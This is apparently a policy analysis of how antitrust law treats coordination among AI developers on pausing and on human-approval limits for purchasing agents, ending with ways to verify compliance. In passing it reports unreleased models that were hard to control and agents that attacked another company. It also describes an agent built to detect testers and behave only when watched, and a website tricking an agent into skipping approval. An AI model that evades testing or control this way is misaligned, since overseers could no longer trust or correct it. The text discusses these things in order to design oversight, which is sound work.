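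The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, and only the department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and rivals, who may collect three times their losses. A sympathetic federal administration therefore gives developers only partial protection. Chatbot subscribers have already sued four developers over their leaders' public support for slowing down.

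### Whether an approval step restricts output

An output restriction is an agreement among competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule, because customers pay more or go without when rivals limit supply together. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a joint pause in AI development has this form, since its members promise to stop developing and releasing products.

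The clause on purchasing agents is less clear-cut. It lets Alder and Birch sell any number of agents at any price, but bars them from selling one that can commit a customer to spending more than $20,000 in 30 days without a person's approval. A customer's lawyer would say that two competitors have agreed to withhold a product people want, which Birch was selling until the day they signed. The firms' lawyers would call the clause a product standard, like a rule that every lawnmower must stop when the user lets go of the handle. The firms' description is probably the better one, because they still compete on price, speed and how well their agents buy, but a court could reasonably accept either.

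Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to restraints that look like output restrictions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did so for limits on televised college football, because a sport cannot exist unless the rival teams agree on some rules. It then struck the limits down under the rule of reason, which gives members a chance to defend their agreement but does not guarantee that they will win. Felstead adds that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, which is certainly true of limits on AI agents.

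A restraint is also more likely to be allowed if it supports a larger project, as the baker's promise supported the sale of his shop, than if it is only a promise to hold back. Suppose Alder and Birch jointly built the countersigning service that would let suppliers confirm a person had approved a large order. A rule requiring both firms' agents to use the service would help make it work.

### The engineers who blamed competition

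American engineers argued in court in the 1970s that competition undermined safety, and they lost. The agreement's members would naturally want to make the same argument, that competition had been weakening their safety limits.

About 12,000 of the National Society of Professional Engineers' 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who designed bridges, factories and other structures for clients. The society's code of ethics barred them from quoting a price that a client could use to compare engineers before hiring one. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and withdraw if that failed. The government sued the society in 1972.

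The society replied that an economical design takes more work than a wasteful one. It argued that engineers who had to win jobs on price would therefore skimp on the design, and that clients who always hired the lowest bidder would endanger the public. The trial court did not investigate whether this was true because it thought the answer made no difference, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and they do not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

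This is awkward for anyone defending a limit on AI agents, because the usual argument for a joint limit is that competition pushes each firm to drop its own. Even good evidence that unbounded agents cause accidents might not help the defense. A memo containing the first payoff table, in which both firms earn more by keeping the limit than by competing freely, would greatly help the plaintiff.

The decision leaves some room for ethical norms. The justices accepted that such norms may "regulate and promote competition" in professional services and that they fall under the rule of reason. They also allowed the society to ask the trial court to let it adopt a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun worried that part of the majority opinion might leave too little "elbowroom" for the professions, as Vile (2009) recounts in *National Society of Professional Engineers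 v. United States (1978)*.

Alder and Birch should therefore argue that their clause makes competition work better. Suppliers who have had orders cancelled by one firm's agent may start refusing orders from every agent, and customers cannot easily tell a careful agent from a reckless one. If more suppliers accepted orders from agents because of a shared approval rule, the firms might sell more agents, so the rule would increase output rather than restrict it. The firms would need evidence of this effect, perhaps from a trial in which some suppliers received only approved orders.

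A narrow clause would also be easier to defend. The justices objected that the engineers' ban applied equally to simple and complicated projects, and to inexperienced and sophisticated clients. The $20,000 threshold already exempts small orders. Letting sophisticated customers opt out would narrow the clause further, but those customers probably place most of the large orders, so the clause would then protect few suppliers.

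Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards frontier AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. That argument is much stronger for an agreement to pause than for one that limits a purchasing agent that annoys suppliers, although the pause has the riskier legal form. A company's lawyers also have to consider the years of litigation that would come before any lenient ruling.

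### Coordinated pausing and its legal risk

How much risk the members take depends largely on how they make their promises. Felstead shows this with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 under the name "Coordinated Pausing". It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
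3. Other developers learn of the failure, stop work on their own similar models and also withhold related research.
4. Researchers investigate the capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Most of the legal trouble comes from step 3. A developer can stop work on its own dangerous model without an agreement, but in step 3 developers whose models have not failed any test also stop.

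Under *voluntary pausing*, developers promise nothing and stop only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, since a section 1 case requires an agreement, and courts do not find one when firms in a concentrated market merely watch and copy each other. Anthropic's 14-day wait is safe for the same reason. A promise that needs a rival's cooperation is riskier. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, which would create an agreement between them.

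The intermediate version uses a *mutual auditor*. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails, or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results. But one firm's failure still reduces another's output, and courts can infer an agreement from separate contracts when rivals each sign with the same middleman knowing that the others will too.

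Under a formal *pausing agreement*, developers contract directly with one another to commission tests, report failures and stop work. This form has the highest legal risk of the three, because a court could treat it as a plain output restriction and condemn it per se.

Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff, because commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection all "establish the existence and terms" of an agreement among competitors. Alder, for example, needs regular inspection reports on Birch to discover a breach in time, and a plaintiff could show those reports to a jury. The engineers' society claimed that it had never enforced its ban on bidding, but the trial court found that it had actively policed its members.

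But the records do not by themselves make an agreement unlawful. If a court applies the rule of reason, a written clause with a narrow purpose and an end date may help the members, because it limits what a plaintiff can accuse them of. A vague understanding would leave less evidence but would also be nearly useless against Birch.

### The same choices for an approval clause

The ranking carries over to the approval step, though one of the forms becomes considerably safer.

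| Form | What Alder and Birch do | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Each sets its own threshold without consulting the other | Low | Either can raise its threshold at any time |
| Separate contracts with one certifier | Each pays for tests of its own agent | Moderate, or lower if neither contract depends on the other firm | Either can let its certificate lapse |
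| Joint clause | Both promise not to sell agents that exceed the limit | High, though probably lower than for a joint pause | A court may refuse to enforce it |

The certifier is less risky here because an approval rule does not need step 3. If Birch loses its certificate for selling an agent that skips approvals, Alder can keep selling as before, so one firm's failure does not reduce the other's output. Alder could still respond to the breach. It would see from the certifier's public list that Birch had lost its certificate, and could then decide for itself whether to keep paying for its own. This preserves much of the threat in the repeated game without a promise between the two firms.

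It is also weaker, because Birch never promised Alder anything and can leave without penalty. That may be acceptable for products that customers can easily switch between, but it would be a poor choice for secret research, where a lead might be permanent.

Whatever form they choose, the firms must not coordinate on prices or customers. Felstead gives the example of two developers agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, to fund safety research. A court would treat this as price fixing, however good the intention. Alder and Birch would have the same problem if they agreed to add $5 to every order to cover the cost of approvals. They also could not agree that Alder would serve businesses and Birch would serve households. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans is risky even without a formal agreement, so a certifier should report whether an agent asks for approval,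 but not when its next version will be ready.

### What an open standards body protects

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. One well-established route is a standards body, which could define "human approval" and publish a test for it. Each firm would decide separately whether to sell agents that pass.

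Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those involved, and offer due process and appeals.

The protection does not extend to the members. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code defines a standards organisation to exclude "the parties participating" in it, and another provision leaves the antitrust treatment of those parties unchanged. The FTC pointed this out in its notice on the new law. If Alder and Birch helped to write a standard and then promised each other to sell nothing else, the Act would protect neither of them, and their promise would still be an agreement between competitors.

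The meaning of "balance" is also unsettled. NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued several makers of such software over a standard for how testers should work. In 2019 the Justice Department gave its reading of the Act's balance requirement, which an article in Competition Policy International (2019) called too narrow, noting that there was little precedent. An AI agreement could face a similar dispute, since AI developers might write the rules for the people who test their agents. A body in which developers held all the votes would run a clear risk of one.

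Two earlier cases show why courts look at who controls a standard. In 1971 an executive of a boiler-equipment maker was also vice-chairman of a committee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The executive helped draft a question to that committee about a safety device made by a competitor, Hydrolevel. The committee chairman's reply suggested that the device was unsafe, and the executive's company showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

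The other case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, whose members included companies, insurers, firefighters and officials, published an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a rival's proposal to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Court ruled that this was not enough, because a standard can be expected to help competition only if safeguards stop members with an economic interest from biasing it.

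Alder could be tempted to do something similar. It might vote for a definition of human approval that its own product meets and Birch's does not, such as one that requires approval through a mobile app when only Alder has an app. Giving seats to suppliers, customers and insurers would make this harder, as would barring firms from voting on tests of a competitor's product.

Joint research is better protected than standards work because the protection covers the participants. Under the same chapter of the U.S. Code, courts may not treat a person's conduct in making or performing a contract to carry out a qualifying joint venture as illegal per se. Alder and Birch could use such a contract to develop tests, or to study how often customers approve bad orders without reading them. If they notified the government of the venture, a customer who proved $10 million in losses could collect $10 million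 instead of $30 million.

But companies could not make the limit on their agents part of a joint venture, because the U.S. Code's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the production of other products or how participants market or provide their products. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Congress create a narrow exception for output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, last a limited time and remain open to review.

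Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, wants enforcers to go further with standards. In his comments to the agencies, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), he argues that collaboration on AI safety tests and standards is ordinarily good for competition, and that influencing product design does not make it unlawful. He would still exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation" from any safe harbour. A joint pause would therefore probably fall outside his safe harbour, while a technical standard for approvals should fall inside it. A joint promise to sell only agents that meet the standard could fall inside or outside.

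### Asking the Justice Department first

The members can also describe their plan to the Justice Department before they start and request a business review letter. The department normally replies that it does not presently intend to challenge the plan, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue if the plan goes ahead.

A favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, which can change, and it doesn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. But only the department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, so the letter would greatly ease the executives' worst fear, criminal prosecution. Applying would also require Alder and Birch to write down exactly what their clause covers, which they need to do anyway.

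Felstead suspects that frontier developers avoided the procedure partly because the department might decline to state its intentions. The developers would then have drawn attention to their plan without learning the department's position. Alder and Birch could reduce that risk by asking first about the certifier, which has the better chance of approval, and later about a joint clause.

General guidance would be less specific but available to everyone. The department and the FTC issued guidelines for collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of a market between them, or for research with at least three independent rival efforts. A market-share limit suits small firms pooling their work, but it is of little use for an agreement to keep agents bounded, because customers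 could buy unbounded agents from the firms with the other 80% of the market. In February 2026 the agencies began asking the public whether to issue new guidance.

### Having the law require the limit

The safest form is a law that requires every firm to include the approval step, because a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with anyone. Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution to the legal problem but thought it the least likely in the near term.

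A law that merely encourages companies to reach an agreement protects them much less. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed fixed stockbrokers' commissions, which would otherwise have been illegal per se, because Congress had told the Securities and Exchange Commission to supervise them and the agency was doing so. In a mutual fund case the same year, the Court said it would infer immunity only if the antitrust laws clearly conflicted with the regulatory system. It treated restrictions of a kind that the statute itself authorised as immune.

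So a federal AI law should either state the approval rule or name an agency to set and supervise it, because officials' support alone does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, the president's signature on the White House accord of 2026 would not protect members who used their regular meetings under it to agree on limits for agents.

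States can also provide immunity, but only if they clearly adopt the restraint as their own policy and actively supervise it. The New York lawmakers' statement calling for "Mutually Agreed Pacing" does neither, so developers who acted on it would have to defend their agreement like any other.

### When carmakers held back cleaner engines

Enforcers have twice accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back technology, and in both cases the technology reduced pollution.

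In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing smog-control equipment. The companies had presented their work as a joint effort to solve the problem, and they shared patents royalty-free. According to the complaint, they also agreed on when to install new devices, so that no company would get ahead of the rest. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls would not be ready until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them a year earlier.

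The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The court's decree barred them from jointly delaying pollution controls and required them to license certain patents without royalties. Since there was no trial, the case shows what the government considered illegal but not how a judge would have ruled on the evidence.

The European Commission ruled against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group in July 2021. Their diesel cars injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides. From 2009 to 2014 the companies coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could drive before a refill, and shared their estimates of how much fluid the cars would use. The Commission found that all of them could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but had assured one another that nobody would try. It fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million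 in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission had never before treated an agreement purely about technical development as a cartel. It told the companies that some of their cooperation was lawful, such as standardising the filler neck for AdBlue.

Alder and Birch want to hold back something that harms outsiders, unlike the carmakers, who held back something that protected outsiders. This difference should matter a great deal under the rule of reason or its European equivalent. But the promises are uncomfortably similar in form, because in both cases competitors agree not to offer a feature they can all build.

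The drafters can at least avoid the carmakers' clearest mistake by setting a minimum amount of supervision and leaving every member free to offer more. No other member should be able to object if Alder requires approval above $5,000 or invents a better way to catch bad orders. A plaintiff would reply that a minimum on supervision also limits autonomy. That is true, but an email in which the two firms agreed not to embarrass each other with safer products would be far worse for them.

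### Public benefits in European and British law

European law gives the members more room to argue that a restriction serves the public. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets all of four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
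2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The members do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The Commission's 1999 decision on washing machines is an encouraging precedent. Manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. The Commission allowed the agreement even though it took some of the cheapest models off the market. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers could still compete on price, brand and other features. An agreement to stop selling purchasing agents that lack an approval step would have much the same structure.

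Alder and Birch might struggle most to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The suppliers who receive cancelled orders are not consumers of purchasing agents, so the benefit to them may not count for much. The firms would have to show that their customers gain too, perhaps by keeping suppliers who would otherwise stop dealing with them. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, wider benefits from sustainability agreements count only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market.

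Under those guidelines, a sustainability agreement may also be indispensable if a firm that acted alone would lose business to its rivals. This is close to the argument that the American engineers could not use. Companies would still have to prove it, and AI safety does not clearly fit the guidelines' description of sustainability. Since 2004, when the EU stopped requiring companies to notify agreements in advance, they have also had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions, and to prove that it does if a regulator or customer later challenges it.

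Britain applies similar conditions under the Competition Act 1998. In October 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its *Green Agreements Guidance*, which treats agreements on climate change more generously than others. Members of a climate agreement may count its benefits to everyone in the United Kingdom, even those who never buy the product. They can bring a draft agreement to the CMA for informal advice, and the CMA does not expect to fine companies that discussed their plan openly and followed the advice. The guidance covers only environmental agreements, so the makers of AI agents could not rely on it. It would be a good model for guidance on AI safety, however.

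British ministers could also exclude an AI agreement from the main ban on anticompetitive agreements, without new legislation, if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Avoiding a catastrophe from frontier AI might meet that standard, but reducing ordinary commercial problems, such as cancelled laptop orders, almost certainly would not.

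American developers cannot ignore these rules, because European and British law can apply to agreements that companies carry out in those markets, wherever the companies are based. Even if Congress granted an exemption, Alder and Birch would still need a separate defence for every agent they sold in Paris or London.

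## The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Congress has not given AI developers an antitrust exemption, which would legally permit conduct among competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said developers needed one for some of their conversations, and six days later chatbot subscribers sued four of the companies. Almost everyone in the debate that followed discussed slowing AI development rather than limiting what agents may do.

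### From an inquiry to a lawsuit

Earlier in the year, on 23 February, the Justice Department and the FTC had asked whether they should replace the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they withdrew in 2024. They took comments until 24 April. In his comments, Abbott warned about overdeterrence, in which firms tend to drop a joint project because they can't tell whether a court will later condemn it, and nobody sees the safety tests or standards it would have produced. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and there was no sign of new guidance by early December.

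Developers therefore had no current guidelines to rely on when Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had written that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026).

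Amodei and Altman may have been referring to different kinds of talks. Companies can compare ways of testing models at fairly low legal risk, but a joint promise to improve models more slowly is an obvious target for an antitrust case. Still, anyone who suspected a conspiracy could conclude that one executive had said the talks needed permission and the other had said they would go ahead without it.

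On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior American official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

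### What the subscribers have to prove

Four subscribers filed the class action *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and allege that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

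The plaintiffs have no leaked email or insider, which plaintiffs in conspiracy cases usually hope to find, so they rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They argue that the companies made their agreement in public. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, other executives accepted it by responding favourably, and OpenAI later confirmed the agreement. They also argue that Amodei's statement that coordination needed a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

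Stan points out that the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. They don't need to, since the engineers' society lost its case over competitive bidding even though nobody had shown that its safety concerns were insincere.

The agreement itself will be hard to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals in the same situation often behave alike without one. An executive who praises a competitor's essay has not promised to do what it recommends. Amodei's essay is also hard to read as an offer to competitors, since he committed Anthropic only to admitting embedded evaluators and said that some forms of coordination would need government support. OpenAI had its own obvious reason to pause training over the summer, after its agents attacked another company.

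Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that rivals were in contact. But the weeks of talks could have covered only testing methods, and as Stan reports it, the statement concerned only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public link to SpaceXAI is weaker and seems to consist mainly of Elon Musk's favourable response to the essay, which Karpf mentions.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their theory that a slowdown reduces the value of a paid subscription. To measure the loss, a court would have to know how good the chatbots would have become without the slowdown. If it decided that a $20 monthly subscription was worth 5% less than it should have been, each subscriber would have lost about 20 cents over the six days between the essay and the lawsuit,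 or 60 cents after damages are tripled. With 50 million subscribers and a year-long slowdown, the tripled damages would be $1.8 billion. The injunction may be easier to get, because plaintiffs can ask for one to prevent a loss that has not happened yet.

No ruling or motion to dismiss had become public by early December. In a separate case, Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports, a California federal judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users who said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by requiring it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The judge also refused to send the users' claims to arbitration. That dispute was about a company and its supplier, so it is a poor guide to how a court will treat an alleged pact among rivals.

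Eleven days after the lawsuit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still joined other firms in signing the White House accord, which includes regular meetings to set standards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### Whether the legal risk is a pretext

The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", a term for building barriers that keep competitors out of a profitable business. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* also describes the exemption as broad, and says the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about it. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow exemption, so either the request had grown or different companies wanted different things.

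David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says the companies are free to slow down on their own. He is right about the law, since a section 1 case requires an agreement, and the companies have shown they can do it. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI stopped training twice. But his argument is weaker for longer pauses. A company that can stop alone for two weeks may not be able to stop for a year, and Amodei thinks safety research needs a year or more.

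The developers' best argument is that legal uncertainty discourages even lawful cooperation. Suppose Alder discovers that a supplier's website can trick its agent into skipping the approval step, and Birch's agent probably has the same flaw. Warning Birch would almost certainly be legal, but Alder's lawyers might still advise against it, because even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive to defend and Alder earns nothing by making Birch's product safer. Before it proposed any slowdown, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows, which is some evidence that its concern is genuine.

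But by mid-September three of the developers had been working together for weeks without a waiver, which suggests that the risk is not high enough to stop every conversation. *Buist* shows that the developers do risk being sued over pace, but it does not show that they would lose.

### The objection that limits protect the largest firms

Critics worry more about who benefits from safety talks than about the talks themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" by big AI companies. They propose a different structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership.

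The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules for AI to a drug approval process designed by brand-name drugmakers, with requirements so expensive that no generic reaches the market. It mainly criticizes Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, which it treats as a restriction on open-source AI.

This objection rests on the fact that a fixed certification cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If certifying an agent costs $500,000 a year, a firm with $500 million in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on certification, while a start-up with $1 million in sales spends half.

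An antitrust exemption alone would do little to protect the leading companies from competition, because rivals that had not agreed to slow down could catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders only if a law also held back those rivals, which is presumably why Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both an exemption and regulation. Yet a company that sincerely feared an accident would also want both, because a slowdown among the leaders achieves little if an outsider overtakes them and builds the same dangerous system. Asking for both is therefore very weak evidence of a company's motives.

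Karpf objects even though he believes Amodei's concern is genuine. He notes that the concern was not strong enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. He would rather have the government enforce rules, and cites a recent argument by Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. On this view, an exemption would let the companies set the pace together even though no one has decided that they should be the ones to set it.

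This is the best objection to an exemption for pacing. Its weakness is that the government was not setting a pace either. Amodei has moved some way towards Karpf's position. In his November essay, he replaces the coordination he had first proposed among companies with joint work by democratic governments and industry, and he asks for legislation. If Congress imposed the limits itself, the companies would hardly need an exemption. Karpf could fairly reply that Amodei, the head of the leading company, had outlined the legislation.

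Opponents of an exemption could use an argument from the same essay. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition already makes AI somewhat safer, and companies that agreed to behave identically would lose that pressure. Amodei also thinks commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, so he does not expect the race to the top to be enough alone. An agreement that set only a minimum would keep some of the pressure to be safer, because Alder could still attract staff and customers by being more careful than the rules require.

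The objection about large firms is fairly weak for an approval step, because a start-up can add an approval button cheaply and without a frontier model. The danger would come from anything the members own together. If Alder and Birch ran the service that countersigns large orders, they could charge a new competitor ten times what they charged themselves, or refuse to serve it.

### Whether guidance would be enough

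In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most who answered opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber chose the panel and published the answers without names or a count, so the answers are more useful for their reasoning than as a measure of expert opinion.

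One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others doubted that Congress could write a good exemption, because a statute may soon be out of date, while agencies can amend or withdraw guidance that no longer works. Two suggested business review letters from the Justice Department; one asked for prompt replies, and the other wished for more confidence in how today's agencies would perform. One expert suggested a standards body instead, and one preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public. At least one would accept an exemption and thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

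In the most careful answer, the writer worried that weighing safety against lost competition would invite agencies to excuse cartels for all sorts of social goals, and said the Supreme Court had arguably ruled out such weighing in the engineers' case. The writer therefore wanted guidance rather than an exemption. But if the Court has ruled out this approach, guidance can't make it lawful. The agencies can decline to sue, but a judge in a private case still has to follow the Court.

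Because *Buist* is a private case, a letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented it. State officials might not defer to the federal government either. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. These attorneys general could sue under federal or state antitrust law.

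Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to compare tests or warn one another about flaws, because the main obstacle for them is their lawyers' caution. It would only weakly protect companies that promise one another to restrict what they sell. A joint clause on approvals is one such promise. Only Congress could reliably protect these promises from private suits, and it would have to override state antitrust laws as well as the Sherman Act. If Alder and Birch don't expect Congress to act, separate contracts with a certifier remain the safer choice.

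### Writing an exemption that a cartel could not use

An exemption for "safety cooperation" would be dangerous because almost any industry can describe its cooperation that way. The American carmakers accused of delaying smog controls had presented their work as a joint effort to reduce pollution, and an exemption for such efforts might have protected them. Congress should therefore specify what the companies may promise as well as the purpose of the promise.

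Abbott's comments to the agencies suggest some of the other conditions, although he was writing about guidance. Besides agreements on prices and customers, he would refuse protection to restraints unrelated to the project's purpose, to rules that shut out rivals without a technical or investment-based reason, and to exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need. An exemption for purchasing agents that followed his conditions, with an expiry date added, might read:

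> For two years, developers may agree on the minimum human approval their purchasing agents must require. They must publish the agreement and let any developer join on equal terms. They may not use it to discuss prices, customers or release dates, or to stop a member from requiring more approval.

This exemption would let Alder and Birch sign their clause. It would not let them raise prices together, exclude a start-up from the countersigning service or hold back a safer product. Because the exemption would expire, they would have to show Congress some results before Congress renewed it.

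A comparable exemption for pacing would be much harder to write. Developers can't agree on how fast to improve their models without revealing something about what they are building and when they expect to finish it, which is the information rivals would need to run a cartel. Abbott lists safeguards that might help, including independent administrators and "clean rooms", where outsiders handle data that competitors must not see. Each developer could give its schedule to an administrator, who would tell it only whether its next training run complied with the limit. But a developer told to wait could still guess that a rival was close behind, and someone would have to decide how much the administrator may reveal when a developer breaks the rules.

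## Checking that the members comply

Whether Alder can check one of Birch's promises depends mostly on where the evidence is. If Birch promises that its agent will ask before placing large orders, Alder can test this by hiring someone to place a large order. But if Birch promises not to reward the agent for cancelling orders, the evidence is in Birch's training code, which customers never see.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector has to observe | Access needed |
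|---|---|---|
| A released agent's behaviour | Whether it waits for approval | An ordinary customer account |
| Permissions and defaults | What the agent can reach, and which settings each customer has | A customer account, plus company records to find private exemptions |
| The training objective | What the developer rewards during training | Training code, data and examples of rewarded behaviour |
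| Models used only inside the company | Which models exist, who uses them and for what | Ongoing access to systems and staff |

### What a customer can test

One test purchase isn't enough to check the approval rule, because Birch might switch approvals off for only some customers. If one customer in ten is exempt, and the testers' accounts look like everyone else's, 29 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one exemption. Far fewer tests may be enough to deter Birch from cheating. With the profits in the first payoff table, a one-in-six chance of discovery each quarter was enough to make cheating unprofitable, and two tests a quarter would have a 19% chance of catching Birch.

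Birch's best way to avoid being caught is to recognise the testers. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and Birch could similarly make its agent comply whenever it suspects an account belongs to a tester. Testers therefore need fresh accounts and realistic orders, and they should ask suppliers which agents have cancelled on them.

An inspector who opens a new account can see the default permissions and whether a customer can turn approvals off, but not an exemption that Birch negotiated privately with its largest customer. To find that, the inspector needs Birch's records of customer settings, and should compare them with its billing records in case Birch has left a customer out.

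An inspector can learn much less about the training objective from an agent's behaviour. Birch might reward one agent only for low prices, and reward another for low prices but also penalise it for cancelled orders. Both could place the same 29 test orders and differ only when cancelling would save a lot of money. The inspector would have to read the code that assigns rewards and check what it rewarded in practice, because a sensible-looking rule can still reward the wrong thing.

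### Models that customers never see

Internal use is the hardest to check, because a model that nobody sells has no customers to test it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

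An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so a clause limited to agents that members sell would not have covered it. If members kept their strongest models internal, outsiders could also test only the weaker ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

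To cover internal agents, an agreement could require each member to keep a register of its unreleased models. The register would record when each model finished training, when staff began using it, and what its agents may do without approval. Amodei's waiting period would also need such a register, because it restricts what a developer does with a model before customers hear of it. Someone would then have to check that the register is complete, which would be very hard to do from outside the company.

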